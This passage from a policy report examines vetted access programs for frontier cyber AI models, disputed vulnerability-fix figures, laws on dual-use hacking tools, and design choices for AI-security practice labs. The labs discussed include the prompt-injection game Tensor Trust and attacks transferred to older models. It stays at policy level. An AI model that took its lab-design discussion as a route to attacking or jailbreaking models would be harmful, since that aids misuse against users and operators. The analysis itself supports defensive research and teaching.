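OpenAI forbids members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out unauthorized tests. It also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. In June 2026, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that security companies could now build GPT-5.5 into their products through the program.

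OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes two levels for these partners. Daybreak Blue is for a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for more closely supervised work such as penetration testing. Customers don't get direct access to the model. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to stay within the limits its users set.

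Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the makers of critical software access to Claude Mythos. In October the company merged it with a second program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
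| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Individuals have to prove their identity and describe their security work. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These checks are reasonable, but a self-taught beginner can't meet the requirements for firms and may have no security work to describe. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its generally available models block most cyber work. Public labs may therefore become more important for beginners as places to learn and show what they can do.

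Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, but the companies have much less control over what those defenders publish. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes a toolkit that the security company SpecterOps built with models from OpenAI's program and then released to everyone. The toolkit finds files that AI coding agents leave on a computer, which can reveal passwords and past conversations. SpecterOps included material to help defenders detect such searches, which only a few of the teams in Happe and Cito's review had done.

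Vetting also does little against attackers who are satisfied with another model. ARTEX users most often chose DeepSeek, which required no such approval.

### Has vetted access reduced attacks?

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners.

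Recorded repairs have lagged far behind findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. By November 2, the record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

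The comparison by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, makes the program look worse than it probably is. People had checked only a fraction of the 37,966 findings, so maintainers couldn't have fixed most of them yet. The record may also miss some fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that it listed 202 in September, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders also can't see unannounced fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

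Even so, Anthropic's figures suggest that defenders lacked time for repairs more than access to a model. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. Companies using an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

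VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws were very useful to them. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what attackers would have found on their own.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it. OpenAI's published figures are even less informative about results. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) a month, which measures use rather than protection.

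Anthropic says high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews, which may make a better test possible. Researchers could compare break-ins and repair times at organizations it approved early with those at similar organizations still waiting.

### What law and platforms allow

According to *Computer misuse offences*, it is an offense in the UK to make or supply a program or data intending it for computer crime, or to supply it believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

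The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance says that suspicion of misuse alone isn't enough. It tells prosecutors to ask whether the developer made the program solely for crime, whether many people use it legitimately, and whether the supplier gave it to vetted professionals or posted it openly. An established lab such as Juice Shop should easily pass this test, even though it is posted openly. A new attack tool bundled with a lab would be harder to justify, because it works on real targets and has no record of legitimate use.

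Rapid7 (2021), which owns Metasploit, argues that the offense endangers open-source testing tools and shared exploit code. The CyberUp Campaign says in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law would reassure researchers. The Record reports that the UK Home Office invites researchers to report flaws but warns them not to break any law. The campaign says this leaves them open to prosecution.

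Germany's equivalent is section 202c of its criminal code. In 2009 the Constitutional Court narrowed it to programs made for crime, excluding those merely suitable for it. But the Gesellschaft für Informatik, a German society of computer scientists, says in *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (Lobbyregister, 2026) that researchers still struggle to prove their work is legitimate. It also objects that the related offenses apply whatever the researcher's motive (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2026). The Justice Ministry drafted a reform to separate security research from crime (BMJ, 2024), but Kipker notes in *The new cybercriminal law* that it would leave section 202c unchanged.

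The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking law. That policy wasn't written for AI, and getting a chatbot to say something harmful may not count as finding a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Account closure matters for labs such as Microsoft's, which depend on the learner's account with a commercial provider, but not for AI Goat.

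GitHub's rules, revised in 2021, allow research code that attackers could also use, but prohibit using the site to support ongoing attacks. Practice labs easily meet these rules, as do many attack tools, so lab makers mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

### Choices for a lab's maker

In the break-even formula, a design choice helps if it reduces the attackers' gain by a larger proportion than the defenders' gain. For example, if leaving out an attack tool cuts the attackers' gain by half and the defenders' by a tenth, the break-even share of malicious learners in the invented base case rises from 0.4% to about 0.7%. If delaying the solutions cuts both gains by a fifth, the break-even share stays the same and the lab helps both groups less.

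| Choice | Likely effect on attackers | Likely effect on defenders | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host the lab instead of offering a download | Fewer attempts, and someone is watching | The host can study attacks, but learners can't rebuild the system | How well defenses work in hosted games; not the effect on real attacks |
| Delay the solutions | Slower copying | Some learners get stuck | Models learn from write-ups; the effect of a delay is inferred |
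| Teach a defense with each attack | Little change | Developers learn what to repair | Repairs in one game; the effect on real products is inferred |
| Use repaired flaws and older models | Exact attacks often fail elsewhere | The basic lesson remains | How well attacks transfer; the effect on learning is inferred |
| Leave out automated attack tools | No ready-made software for real targets | Slower retesting | Attackers' use of public tools; the effect of leaving them out is inferred |

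Hosting has the most mixed effects. It prevents learners from leaving vulnerable copies online and lets the maker close the lab, but it also gives a hostile host a list of talented people to recruit. Developers also learn less about redesigning a system if they can't change it. One compromise is to host the attack exercises and let people download a version for practicing repairs, though an attacker could practice on that version too.

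Delaying solutions probably achieves the least. Players publish their own, as yashfren did for PortSwigger's labs, and a teacher can't easily help a stuck student without solutions. Delaying them until the last day of a contest makes sense because it keeps the competition fair.

Teaching defenses has little downside, even though attackers can skip those lessons. In Tensor Trust, players' repairs stopped identical attacks far better than they stopped looser variants, which suggests that a lab should test each repair against attacks the learner hasn't seen.

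Practicing on older models may lead both attackers and defenders to think that real products are easier to trick than they are. The lab's maker can correct this by letting people try the same exercise on a current model, without publishing any attack that works on it.

The evidence is strongest for leaving out automation, because both Litvak's map and the ARTEX attacks show criminals using published tools. Developers still need some automation to retest their repairs, so a maker could supply a tool that works only on the lab. A skilled programmer could remove that restriction, but it would stop people who only want to type in a victim's address and run the tool. Teachers who need a more general tool could get it separately after a check.

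A maker who is unsure can publish the lab and its defensive lessons first, and add other material later. Releasing everything and withdrawing some of it later doesn't work, as ARTEX's withdrawal showed. Restraint by one maker will achieve little if the next lab includes the same tool, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose rules for a whole field. OWASP could start by asking all its lab projects to keep general attack tools out of the download.
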